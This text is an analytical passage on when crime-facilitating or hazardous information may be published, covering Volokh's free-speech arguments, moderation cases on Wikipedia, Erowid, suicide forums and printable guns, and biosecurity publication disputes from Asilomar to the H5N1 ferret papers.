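Intent is also hard to prove. Jurors cannot observe a speaker's purpose, so they infer it from what the speaker has said before. The best evidence that an article on growing marijuana was meant to help growers may be that its author campaigns for legalisation. A biochemist who writes about how people make an illegal drug therefore has reason to keep quiet about wanting it legalised. Volokh suspects that something similar happened to Eugene Debs, the socialist leader convicted over a speech against the draft in the First World War. Debs had not clearly told anyone to break the law, but because he was a socialist, jurors may have assumed that he wanted people to.

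A writer's intent also doesn't change what readers learn. Volokh imagines two reporters who reveal that investigators have secretly demanded a library's records. One regrets that the story may warn a suspect, and the other hopes it will. Both stories give the public and the suspect the same information.

The remaining argument for considering intent is that it affects blame. Volokh agrees that publishing something in order to help criminals is worse than publishing it with regret that it might help them. Courts judge purpose in other cases, including treason. After the Second World War the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Hans Haupt, who had sheltered his son, a Nazi saboteur, and claimed that he had acted from parental love. The jury could consider his earlier statements in favour of Germany, but the case against him also included the act of sheltering a saboteur. When the offence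 consists only of publishing something, the defendant's politics may be most of the evidence.

Volokh has the better argument about publication. His objections are much weaker when someone helps a particular person, because the recipient's stated plans show what the help is for, and the law requires only that the helper know this. His approach would leave paragraph (2)(B) of the bomb-making law largely intact but rule out most uses of (2)(A) against people who publish instructions for ordinary bombs.

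### Three cases

Gillman and colleagues pose a hypothetical in which a man blowing up tree stumps teaches someone how to make a bomb, and the pupil later makes one to injure someone. Volokh would not punish the teacher if he knew nothing of that plan. But if a friend tells an explosives worker at a quarry that he wants to bomb his former office and asks how to make a pipe bomb, answering him is a crime under both Volokh's approach and paragraph (2)(B), even if the worker hopes the friend will lose his nerve.

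Suppose the worker posts the same advice online for anyone interested. A pipe bomb cannot kill tens of thousands of people, so Volokh would protect the post, even if the worker's experience makes it more useful than anything in a library and even if somebody dies as a result. Under (2)(A), he would be guilty only if he wanted to help bombers.

The 2001 mousepox paper is a harder case because it described how to make a vaccine-resistant form of the virus, and the technique might also work on smallpox. Scientists had obvious lawful uses for the paper, so only the exception for mass killing could apply. Volokh thinks the paper helped to prove that governments needed to confront the threat but also made the threat worse, though terrorists might have done the same work without it. He does not say whether a court should have blocked its publication. A vaccine-resistant smallpox epidemic would easily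 pass his threshold, but the paper was about a mouse disease, and a judge who may not consider probability has no obvious way to take that into account.

Volokh mentions discussion of possible security gaps at nuclear power plants as a contested case but does not resolve it. It is unclear whether sabotage of a plant could kill tens of thousands of people, or whether cancers appearing years later would count as deaths "in one incident". The answer should also depend on what the discussion contains. Readers have no lawful use for a working door code, so Volokh's rule about passwords already covers it. A report that guards keep failing their drills exposes an official failure, and publicity may be the quickest way to correct it.

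A description of one specific weakness is a harder case, because it may help both an attacker and a public that wants the plant made safe. Volokh observes that a ban works better on facts about a particular place than on general knowledge, because few people know those facts at first. But such a ban would also help officials who would rather hide a mistake than fix it. The plant's operator can usually repair a weakness, so coordinated disclosure would probably work better than permanent secrecy.

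### Objections from both sides

Volokh thinks his exception would almost certainly suppress some valuable speech, and he sees a substantial possibility that it would lead courts and legislatures to accept broader restrictions. Lawyers argue by analogy, so each exception makes the next one easier to defend. He admits that he argued this way himself, using the existing exceptions for threats and false statements to support new ones.

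People who want more restriction can reply that the attacks that happen are small ones. Bakken (2000) reports in *Providing the Recipe for Destruction* that federal agents recovered bomb-making literature while investigating at least 30 bombings between 1985 and June 1996. Bakken argues that detailed instructions for crime are a form of aid and deserve no protection, whereas Volokh's threshold would leave nearly all such manuals legal. Even Justice Douglas, who later thought that no court could ever stop a newspaper from printing the news, wrote in 1951 that "the teaching of methods of terror" should be "beyond the pale".

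This is a serious objection, because Volokh accepts real deaths to protect some texts that add little to any debate. But a ban is worthwhile only if it saves lives. Volokh argues that to remove the manuals from the web, the government would have to punish publishers who merely know that criminals may read them, and make search engines and internet providers block foreign copies. Even then, some of the information would remain in chemistry books. The recovered literature does not show how many of those bombers would have given up under such a ban.

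Civil libertarians object that even the existing law goes too far. The Cato Institute's *Terrorism* (1997) pointed out that Americans had always been free to publish information about making firearms and explosives. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported the argument that Feinstein's proposal attacked speech even though conspiracy law already covered people who help with a crime. The department had answered that existing laws left gaps. Conspiracy, for example, requires an agreement, and the retired burglar never agreed to any theft.

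Their case against the exception for mass killing is stronger. Volokh concedes that the exception would require the public to trust the government far more than free-speech law normally does. He also concedes that secrecy might hinder work on vaccines and detectors more than it hinders attackers, especially if classified research turns out to be much less effective than open research. A ban could then cause deaths on an enormous scale, and a court that considered only the harm from publication would overlook them.

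## What online communities allowed and removed

Unlike the American government, website operators may remove almost anything they like. So volunteer editors, moderators and company lawyers have settled most disputes about hazardous material online, usually without guidance from a judge or statute. Many began by favoring openness, as scientists and courts did, but later removed much material that could hurt only one person at a time.

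### Describing and instructing

Volunteers write Wikipedia's rules as well as its articles, and they settle disagreements by discussion. The policy "What Wikipedia is not" contains two rules that affect dangerous knowledge. Wikipedia "is not censored", so editors do not remove material merely because readers find it offensive or an organisation wants to keep its affairs secret. They do remove material that breaks American law or another Wikipedia rule. Wikipedia is also not a manual, so an article may describe how people do something but may not instruct the reader "in the imperative mood".

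Together these rules let an article on an explosive cover its chemistry, its history and the accidents it has caused, while discouraging a numbered recipe. The rule against manuals is about style, not safety. It also excludes cooking instructions, video-game guides and medical advice, some of which editors can move to Wikibooks, a sister site. Editors can make a forbidden instruction acceptable by rephrasing it as a statement. In the policy's own example, "Do not give aspirin" becomes a statement that the World Health Organization advises against aspirin, which gives a parent the same information.

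Wikipedia's other rules probably keep out more dangerous detail. Articles should summarise accepted knowledge, and editors may not add unpublished findings or reprint whole documents. Information therefore seldom appears first on Wikipedia, although a clear summary can still save someone a long search. The policy also discourages editors from anticipating bad ideas that nobody has had yet, which is a small precaution against what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

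### The inkblots

In June 2009 James Heilman, an emergency-room doctor from Saskatchewan, added all ten inkblots of the Rorschach personality test to Wikipedia's article on the test, along with the most common answers. A psychologist giving the test asks what each blot looks like, and a patient who has studied the usual answers can repeat them. Cohen (2009), in *A Rorschach cheat sheet on Wikipedia?*, reported that psychologists compared the page to an answer sheet for next year's SAT, the American college entrance test.

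The test's publisher considered suing. According to The Signpost's *In the news* (2009), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the chief lawyer of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, seemed unconcerned. The blots were out of copyright in the United States. The Register's *Doctor investigated for posting inkblots to Wikipedia* (2009) described a misconduct investigation of Heilman that began after at least two psychologists complained to his professional body. The great majority of Wikipedia's users wanted to keep the images, and the images stayed. Editors set up a temporary filter to stop people from deleting them, and newspapers reprinted them. Nicholson pointed out in *Answers to the Rorschach Test Revealed* that the blots had already been public for more than 30 years.

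Heilman compared the blots to an eye chart, which anyone can memorise and which doctors still find useful. The comparison works for patients who want help, because they have no reason to cheat, but it works badly for people who have one, such as a parent in a custody dispute or a driver with poor sight who needs to keep a licence.

Researchers later tested the psychologists' worry on 50 volunteers. Each read either the Wikipedia article or an irrelevant one, then took the test with a cash incentive to appear healthy. Those who had read about the test gave more of the common answers and scored higher on three other measures, but these three differences disappeared when the researchers controlled for the common answers. This suggests that the list of answers did more damage than the pictures, so Wikipedia might have kept the blots and removed the list. Removing the list would have achieved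 little by itself, however. Other researchers who searched for the test online judged that 19% of the top 88 results directly threatened its security, and they found sensitive details on psychologists' own websites.

### The French radio station

In March 2013 the DCRI, then France's domestic intelligence agency, asked the Wikimedia Foundation to delete a French-language Wikipedia article about Pierre-sur-Haute, a hilltop military radio station that might relay an order to fire French nuclear weapons. The Foundation asked which passages were the problem and noted that the article closely followed a 2004 documentary that a local television station had made with the air force's cooperation.

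The agency then threatened to detain Rémi Mathis, a volunteer administrator and president of Wikimedia France, unless he deleted the article. He deleted it, and a contributor in Switzerland promptly restored it. The attempt to suppress the article drew readers to it, as Thatcher's attempt had with *Spycatcher*. The article briefly became the most-read page on French Wikipedia, with more than 120,000 views in one weekend.

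This dispute had the clearest connection to weapons of mass killing of any in Wikipedia's history, but the connection was to the station, and the agency would not identify a sensitive sentence in the article. Agencies that protect secrets have a reason to be vague, because pointing out the sensitive passage tells everyone where to look. Like the mathematicians who advised the NSA without security clearances, the Foundation could judge only by what was public. It probably judged correctly, because the film was already available, but it could not have known if a sentence in the article really had been dangerous.

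### Why Erowid tells drug users more

Erowid, a website on mind-altering drugs, has published information on doses, effects and dangers since 1995. Its founders, a couple who call themselves Earth and Fire, explain why in *Towards a Culture of Responsible Psychoactive Drug Use* (Cato Unbound, 2008). They argue that people will take drugs whatever the law is, since a century of rising penalties has not reduced use. Most users would rather not get hurt, so they will take smaller doses and avoid dangerous combinations if someone tells them how. The founders say official sources exaggerate the risks and leave out the pleasures, so readers who know better distrust even the true warnings and rely on friends. They conclude that accurate public information should reduce injuries.

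The founders' main evidence that readers act on such information is a pilot study of 12 adventurous drug users by the toxicologist Edward Boyer and colleagues. The sample is too small to prove much, but all 12 had changed their drug use after reading about drugs online, though only eight had done so to reduce the risks.

Boyer changed his mind about Erowid. Witt reports in *A Field Guide to Psychedelics* that in 1997 Boyer treated two high-school students who had learned online how to make the sedative GHB. In 2001 he warned in a medical journal that Erowid and similar sites were outranking federal antidrug sites in search results. Over the next few years, as Erowid added pages on new drugs, he saw no influx of poisonings in his emergency department, and he began using the site to learn what street names meant. This is one doctor's experience at one hospital, and it can't show what would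 have happened without the site, but he had started out as a critic. A scholarly review, *Navigating through toxicological data*, now lists Erowid among toxicology's information sources.

Robert DuPont, the first director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, objected that the site should simply tell people not to take a drug like oxycodone. Earth replied that saying no to one drug amounts to saying yes to all the others, but a site can warn people off the worst drugs without recommending the rest. The founders' point about trust is a better answer, because readers who distrust a blanket "don't" may also ignore the advice on overdoses.

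Erowid publishes drug information for anyone to read, but tells its volunteers not to give "specific advice to individuals" that could help them commit a crime. This is roughly the difference between writing a chemistry textbook and acting as someone's chemist. The site admits that the rule limits the help it can offer. Someone with a heart condition who asks about a dose may need a personal answer far more than a general page.

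Erowid also publishes recipes. Its *Publishing & First Amendment Case Law* (2001) defends posting a method of making LSD as useful for chemistry teaching, licensed production and the historical record. The site relies partly on its lack of criminal purpose, contrasting itself with a man named Barnett, who sold mail-order instructions for making PCP. In 1982 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not shield him from prosecution.

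Erowid's dosage tables and synthesis instructions are a hard case for Wikipedia's distinction between explanation and recipe. Both are recipes, but a dosage table may prevent an overdose, while knowing how to make LSD does little to make taking it safer. Harm reduction therefore adds almost nothing to the case for publishing the synthesis, which has to rest on the general argument for free publication. How readers will use the instructions is what matters, and the wording is a poor guide to that.

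GHB is also a hard case for the idea that adults may take risks with their own bodies. Information about its effects can protect users, and Erowid posted its first warnings in 1996 after a friend accidentally took too much. But rapists have used GHB to drug their victims. A page about the drug may help a user, an attacker and a doctor treating the victim, but the argument that adults may take their own risks applies only to the user.

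### Suicide forums

Websites heavily restricted information about suicide, so they did not consistently leave adults free to risk their own lives. In 2018 Reddit, a network of discussion groups, used its rule against encouraging physical harm to close a group whose members discussed ways of killing themselves. It kept a support group whose moderators forbid advice on methods. Former members of the closed group moved to an independent forum, and the New York Times later identified 45 people who had spent time there and then killed themselves. Microsoft lowered the forum's position in its search results. After Britain's media regulator began investigating in 2025, the forum blocked British visitors but stayed open elsewhere.

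The case for restriction is that a suicidal crisis often passes and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so keeping a method from someone for one night may save that person's life. Some evidence comes from Vienna, where newspapers agreed in 1987 to stop reporting subway suicides in dramatic detail. Suicides and attempts on the subway fell by roughly 80% between the first and second halves of that year. But newspapers reach people who were not looking for a method, so this is only indirect evidence about a forum that people seek out. Closing the Reddit group may also have sent its members somewhere worse.

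Courts and legislatures have also restricted this speech, even when only one life is at stake. In England it is a crime to do something intended to encourage or assist suicide, even if the offender has no particular person in mind. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and gave strangers instructions for killing themselves. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, including by words alone, but not for merely encouraging one.

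The difficult case is a terminally ill adult with a settled wish to die. A public website cannot distinguish that person from a teenager in a temporary crisis, but a doctor can try, and places that permit assisted dying require doctors to assess each patient. Personal help that includes such an assessment is safer than publication, although in the poisoner's case personal help was worse than the textbook.

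### Printable guns

In December 2012, days after the Sandy Hook school shooting, the 3D-printer company MakerBot removed gun parts from its library of printable designs, citing its existing terms. Cody Wilson, a Texas law student, responded by starting his own site, and in May 2013 his group posted the files for a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told Wilson to take the files down while it decided whether they fell under the arms export rules, which it had previously used against encryption software. Wilson complied, but others had already copied the files to file-sharing sites.

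Wilson and his allies sued in 2015. The government won the early rulings but agreed in 2018 to let him publish. A federal judge in Seattle blocked that agreement at the request of several states. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post files that a printer can readily turn into a gun. Copies of the files kept circulating, and designers produced better weapons. In December 2024 police said the gun they had found on the man accused of killing a health-insurance executive in New York appeared to be partly 3D-printed.

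A gun file is more than a recipe because the printer follows the instructions, and its owner need not understand them. The government had argued that the code on Karn's encryption disk did the user's work, and this argument is more convincing for guns than it was for ciphers. Even for guns, the argument was only partly true in 2013, when printing a working pistol took some skill. American adults could also legally buy a much better gun, so the files were most useful to people legally barred from owning one, including many people abroad.

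In August 2018 Facebook also banned links to sites that shared the files. People who post links often argue that they publish nothing themselves and that readers could find the material anyway. An American court rejected that defence in 2000, after a hacker magazine that could no longer host a program for unlocking DVDs linked to other copies. But a ban on links is hard to apply to a reporter who names a suicide forum to expose it. Readers can find the forum by searching for its name almost as easily as by following a link, so a site that wants to avoid sending people there has to consider names too.

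### Explosives and hacking lessons

Facebook's published rules banned instructions for making explosives unless the context clearly showed a peaceful purpose, such as science teaching or fireworks. Moderators removed instructions for other weapons only if there was some sign that the goal was to injure or kill. Under the federal bomb-making law, prosecutors must prove a criminal purpose, but Facebook's explosives rule required the person posting to make a peaceful purpose clear. Deleted posts could reappear elsewhere, and libraries still held the manuals for miners and farmers.

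YouTube banned "instructional hacking", which it described as showing people how to get past a computer's security or steal passwords. In July 2019 it removed computer security teacher Kody Kinzie's video about setting off fireworks over Wi-Fi. After other security teachers protested, YouTube restored the video and called the removal a mistake. A ban on hacking instructions also covers lessons for people who defend computers. GitHub faced the same objection when it removed attack code in 2021.

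### Harm to one person

Volokh's exception for mass killing would not have covered the suicide group, the pistol or the hacking lesson. His defenders can reply that he never meant it for moderators. A site that deletes a post needs less justification than a government that threatens prison, because the author can still publish elsewhere. That is sound as a point about law, but weaker when a few companies decide what most people see. Facebook's ban on links affected far more readers than any injunction against a small magazine could have.

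Moderators also had reason to consider probability, which Volokh leaves out. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, while attacks that kill tens of thousands are extremely rare. A site with millions of members will certainly have some who are suicidal but may never have one who could build a nuclear or biological weapon. Moderators trying to prevent as many deaths as possible would therefore have started with suicide, even though each suicide is a single death.

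## Biology from Asilomar to the H5N1 papers

Virologists face the reverse of the moderators' problem. Hardly anyone who reads a virology journal wants to hurt people, but one reader who started an epidemic could kill more people than bombs made from manuals ever have. The National Academies placed biology between nuclear physics and cryptography. A biological weapon takes more than pencil and paper, but the materials are easier to get than plutonium, and many ordinary laboratories could make enough of a pathogen to cause deaths and panic. The science behind a weapon is also basically the same as the science behind a vaccine.

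Scientists and officials can stop a risky experiment, or they can let it go ahead but hold back the paper. Over fifty years they have tried stopping experiments, then holding back papers, then stopping experiments again.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide when to resume. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, and to keep postponing a few experiments that no laboratory could yet do safely. The National Institutes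 of Health (NIH), the main funder of American academic medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines for its grantees in 1976.

The scientists at Asilomar put no limits on publishing. They feared accidents, and the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The absence of publishing limits may help explain why biologists kept to their pause, whereas Szilard's plan for secrecy in nuclear physics had collapsed. Szilard had wanted Joliot to hide a finished result, while Berg made his request publicly and mostly asked biologists not to start the experiments, so few of them had results to withhold.

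### Mousepox and polio

In 2001 the worry shifted to misuse with the mousepox paper that Volokh discusses. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations had given the virus, a relative of smallpox, a gene that affects the immune system, and the modified virus killed even vaccinated mice. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in full.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the argument that followed. The Australian government had concluded that publication was safer, largely because another team might add such a gene to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Critics thought that information on how to alter a virus that kills 30% of those it infects could only endanger people. A second group at the same institution said that anyone could have predicted the result, so nobody should have done the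 experiment. If that group was right, the paper was of little use to an attacker or as a warning. Some specialists thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough. It also prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

Stories also circulated about researchers who got a surprising and dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and told nobody. If the stories are true, voluntary withholding is more common in biology than the published cases suggest.

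In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook, New York, reported in *Science* that it had built working poliovirus from mail-order DNA, using the virus's published genetic sequence. The journal printed the paper in full, and a congressman introduced a resolution criticising it for doing so. Poliovirus would make a poor weapon in a vaccinated country, but the paper was alarming because it showed that a laboratory could remake a virus from its sequence, so an eradicated disease might not be gone for good. This general idea is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and cutting the methods section would not have removed it.

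### Editors and the Fink report

The American Society for Microbiology decided not to restrict the methods sections in its 11 journals but had reviewers look out for security risks. In the first seven months of 2003 it received 8,557 manuscripts, gave 262 of them special screening, and sent none to its full publication board.

In January 2003 scientists and security officials met in Washington for a workshop on the problem. A month later the editors of *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and other leading journals issued a joint statement. They accepted that the harm from a paper might outweigh its benefit, and that an editor should then have it changed or decline to publish it, but they insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. The statement did not explain how an editor should weigh harm against benefit, and most editors know little about terrorism.

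A National Academies committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, preferred to intervene earlier. Its 2004 report recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiment before they began: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it escape detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The mousepox experiment belongs to the first kind. A committee at the scientist's own institution would do the first review.

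The Fink committee left decisions about publication to scientists and editors. It concluded that mandatory controls on information would be "difficult and expensive with little likely gain in genuine security". It cited the number of papers involved and the ban on classified research at major universities. Because of that ban, secrecy would make the government lose the graduate students and young researchers who do much of the work. Biologists, unlike nuclear physicists and cryptographers, also had no tradition of dealing with security agencies. Existing rules on who could hold dangerous pathogens had already led some laboratories to destroy archived samples.

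On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB, whose members were mostly outside scientists. Its first test came in 2005, after researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed at least 50 million people, from gene sequences that another team had recovered from victims' preserved tissue. The health secretary asked the board to review the papers just before they came out. The board voted unanimously for publication and asked only for some added text on the papers' value to public health and the safety precautions. Information about such a deadly virus seemed as good a candidate as any for Volokh's exception for mass killing, but *Science* and *Nature* published it.

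### The ferret studies

H5N1 is a bird flu that seldom infects people. By the end of 2011 there were about 600 known human cases, and more than half of the patients had died. The true death rate is probably lower, since doctors miss mild cases. Nearly all the known patients had caught the virus from birds, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used in place of people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus. The NIH funded both studies. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

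The biosecurity board reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that members wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but feared that the details would let someone else make such a virus. In December the board therefore advised the journals to publish the conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Vetted experts would get the full data and methods. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the board also feared full publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

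The advice was not legally binding, but it made front-page news. Physics Today's *Dilemma of freedom vs. security confronts science in a new way* (2012) collected the coverage. *Science* told reporters it had not received such a request since becoming the journal of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1900. Its editor, Bruce Alberts, said he would probably withhold some information, but only if the government created a system for sharing it with legitimate scientists worldwide who needed it. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, took a similar position.

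The editors were willing to keep their 2003 promise, on a condition that only the government could meet. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments.

### Geneva and the second vote

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts, mainly flu researchers, to Geneva, where Fouchier and Kawaoka explained their work. The participants favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay of a few months to explain the benefits to the public and calm fears about safety. They judged that sharing the details only with people who needed them was impractical. But they also agreed to extend the pause on experiments until the safety of the laboratories had been reviewed. Like the scientists at Asilomar, they were more willing to limit experiments than publication.

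David Fidler, a specialist in security law at Indiana University, pointed out that this did not break the deadlock, because American officials still opposed full publication. The government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March, heard from the two scientists and received a classified security briefing. Members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific revision.

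The board favoured unrestricted communication of research unless someone could directly misuse it to create a significant, near-term danger, or unless the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The first test resembles the "immediate" harm that Justice Stewart looked for in the Pentagon Papers case, and the second is closer to Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb. In its short public statement, NSABB (2012) mentioned only the first test, the one the majority relied on.

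The majority thought that neither paper described a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. In CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), Alberts made the same point about Fouchier's virus, saying it had killed only animals given extremely high doses directly into the windpipe, not ferrets that caught it from one another. The six dissenters thought that the altered viruses were apparently as dangerous as the parent strain, which was known to kill people, and that the paper would help someone misuse the work in the near term. The two sides disagreed much more about what the paper enabled than about the principle.

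They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, that focusing on these mutations might distract people from more important ones, and that existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The minority probably had the better argument about the short term. But the majority thought the danger was some way off too, and the board had started from a presumption of openness.

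Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* in June.

### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, a board member who still had concerns about Fouchier's paper, complained about the March meeting in a 12 April letter to an NIH official. Maher reported on the leaked letter in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm runs the infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota that publishes CIDRAP's news.

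Osterholm wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Many of the experts did this kind of flu research and had an interest in the decision. He had suggested disinterested scientists, but the organisers had not invited them. Members heard that the papers would help surveillance, but nobody who did front-line surveillance was there to comment. He thought the security briefing had swayed many members, and he called it one of the most incomplete he had ever attended.

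The board says the people it consulted included public health officials, journal editors and security specialists, so the meeting included more than flu researchers. But that does not answer the complaint about surveillance, the benefit the majority stressed.

Osterholm's most important point was that members could vote only for full publication or for none. Officials had decided before the meeting that redaction was too difficult to carry out, and had in effect withdrawn that option. The 12-to-6 vote therefore shows how many members preferred full publication to none, but not how many would still have chosen redaction. He thought the government had only postponed the problem, because he had heard at the meeting that Fouchier already had another result that would raise the same questions.

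### Why redaction failed

Nobody had built the system that the editors required. All 18 of the board's voting members agreed that one was needed, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Export law was probably one of them. Its exemption for fundamental research covers only results meant for publication, so a methods section sent privately to selected colleagues abroad might have needed a licence. Freedom-of-information law was probably another, since anyone could have requested any copy held by federal officials.

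The list of recipients would also have been long, and each added name would have made a leak more likely. H5N1 was circulating in poultry in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, and the people who might look for the mutations worked there. An American official would have had to decide which laboratories in those countries to trust. The board worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and become less willing to cooperate.

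Much of the sensitive information had already spread. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who wanted much stricter controls on the experiments, said that many flu researchers had seen the papers and that there was little to gain by restricting them. Even a redacted paper would have revealed that H5N1 could spread between mammals, and the board described the techniques as well known. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports Fouchier as saying that his team and Kawaoka's had independently found some of the same mutations, which came as "a shock" to both. Another skilled team might therefore have found them too.

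The board also came in very late. By the time members read the manuscripts, the experiments were finished, Fouchier had described his in public and both papers were with journals. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether to release something draws attention to it and shows attackers which methods experts fear most. They cite reporting that al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because of American concern about bioterrorism. The front-page stories of December 2011 may have created another such attention hazard.

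The scientists had months between the first advice and publication to clarify their findings, but no vaccine was due by the end of that time, whereas a patch would have been due for a software flaw.

None of this proves that redaction can never work. Officials tried to improvise controlled access within weeks, for a result that people on several continents wanted, after the news was out. A system that already existed, with its legal problems solved and its members vetted, might have done better. (AI companies later built something of the kind for their models.)

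### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a legal power that the American board lacked. European rules require a licence to export certain dual-use goods and technology, including information about listed pathogens, but they exempt basic scientific research. In March 2012 Dutch officials were examining whether the rules let them block Fouchier's paper, and they later insisted that he needed a licence to send the revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington. Fouchier thought the demand was wrong in principle but applied to avoid delaying the paper. He received the licence in April.

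His employer then went to court. In 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government, ruling that the exemption for basic research did not cover the paper. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the demand had been lawful, because the licence had been granted and the paper already published. As in the *Progressive* case, the information became public before a higher court had settled the law.

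Under the Dutch government's reading, a scientist could need an official's permission to submit an unclassified paper to a foreign journal, as Bernstein had needed it for his encryption code. The Dutch had a much stronger case for control, because a flu pandemic could kill millions of people. But an export licence is an awkward way to control a paper, because Fouchier could have sent the same manuscript to a Dutch journal without one, and foreign readers could have learned just as much from it there.

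### A toxin and a poxvirus

In 2013 researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and concluded that no existing antitoxin worked against it. With the agreement of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, they withheld its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment. A similar attempt to redact the H5N1 papers had failed a year earlier. Redaction was easier to arrange this time because only one team had the information and it wanted to withhold it.

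The secrecy also restricted who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was a hybrid resembling two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Lewis and colleagues take this as evidence that too much caution can make it harder to find out how dangerous something is. They also quote a commentary by Paul Keim, who had chaired the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute. A scientist who withholds a sequence for safety also keeps a lead over competitors, and Keim thought it unethical to hold competitors back for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

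A team at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. An American drug company funded the work, hoping to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Two prominent journals rejected the team's paper. *PLOS ONE* sent it to its committee on dual-use research, which thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and published it in January 2018. Critics said the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Defenders replied that the poliovirus paper had shown sixteen years earlier that a virus could be built from synthetic DNA.

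Lewis and colleagues think that "openness or secrecy" is the wrong question to ask about such cases, and make three recommendations.

1. Try to predict which work will produce hazardous information before anyone does it.
2. Work out how much the information would help good and bad actors, compared with what is already available.
3. Disclose it in whatever way puts the bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

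For the second step, they compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle. A piece matters less when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to discover matters most. It also matters who the adversaries are. A few sophisticated ones will probably find an easy result themselves, so publishing it adds little risk. If there are many unskilled ones, publishing even an easy result may help some who would otherwise have been stopped.

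They apply this to three of the cases. The worst outcome from the new botulinum toxin was no more than a weapon of terror, because even state weapons programmes had found toxins very hard to spread among large numbers of people. That favoured at least limited disclosure. The worst outcome from mousepox was a vaccine-resistant smallpox epidemic, so the reasons for publishing had to be much stronger. H5N1 was a dilemma because the threat could also arise naturally. Publishing the mutations might help a terrorist, but withholding them might leave people less prepared for a natural outbreak.

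They mention horsepox only in passing, as a recent sign that the existing arrangements sometimes fail. By their own tests, though, it looks like a weaker case for full publication than the toxin. The worst outcome was again smallpox, and the company could have developed its vaccine without a detailed method appearing in a journal. The toxin's sequence was something that defenders needed and could not get. If so, the scientists withheld the less dangerous result and published the more dangerous one. (How much either would really have helped an attacker is a matter for the evidence on added help.)

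The recommendations are sensible but still require guesswork. Lewis and colleagues advise that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more careful, because underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. The Californian researchers were careful for that reason, and their caution helped to keep everyone uncertain. Lewis and colleagues respond that information clarifying a hazard is very valuable. That supports getting samples to other laboratories quickly, even when the public has to wait.

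The second and third recommendations also depend heavily on the first, because they are hard to follow once a result exists and its discoverers want credit for it. American policy had been moving in the same direction since the day before the second H5N1 vote.

### From papers to grants

On 29 March 2012 the US government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern". The term covers life-science research reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. It is much narrower than "dual use", which describes a great deal of biology. The policy governed federal funding, so it could stop or change an experiment years before there was a paper.

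| Policy | What it covered | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federally funded experiments of seven kinds, with 15 listed pathogens and toxins | The funding agency |
| 2014 | The same kinds of experiment, at any institution with federal life-science money | The institution, working with the agency |
| 2017 | Work expected to create or enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic | A panel in the funding department, before it paid |
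| 2024 | Both categories, with a longer list of pathogens | The scientist, the institution and the agency |
| 2026 | Work with any biological agent | The same three, plus one national review body |

The early lists had large gaps. Neither mousepox nor horsepox was among the 15 agents. Lewis and colleagues accept that regulations need clear lines but point out that hazardous work outside those lines is easy to imagine.

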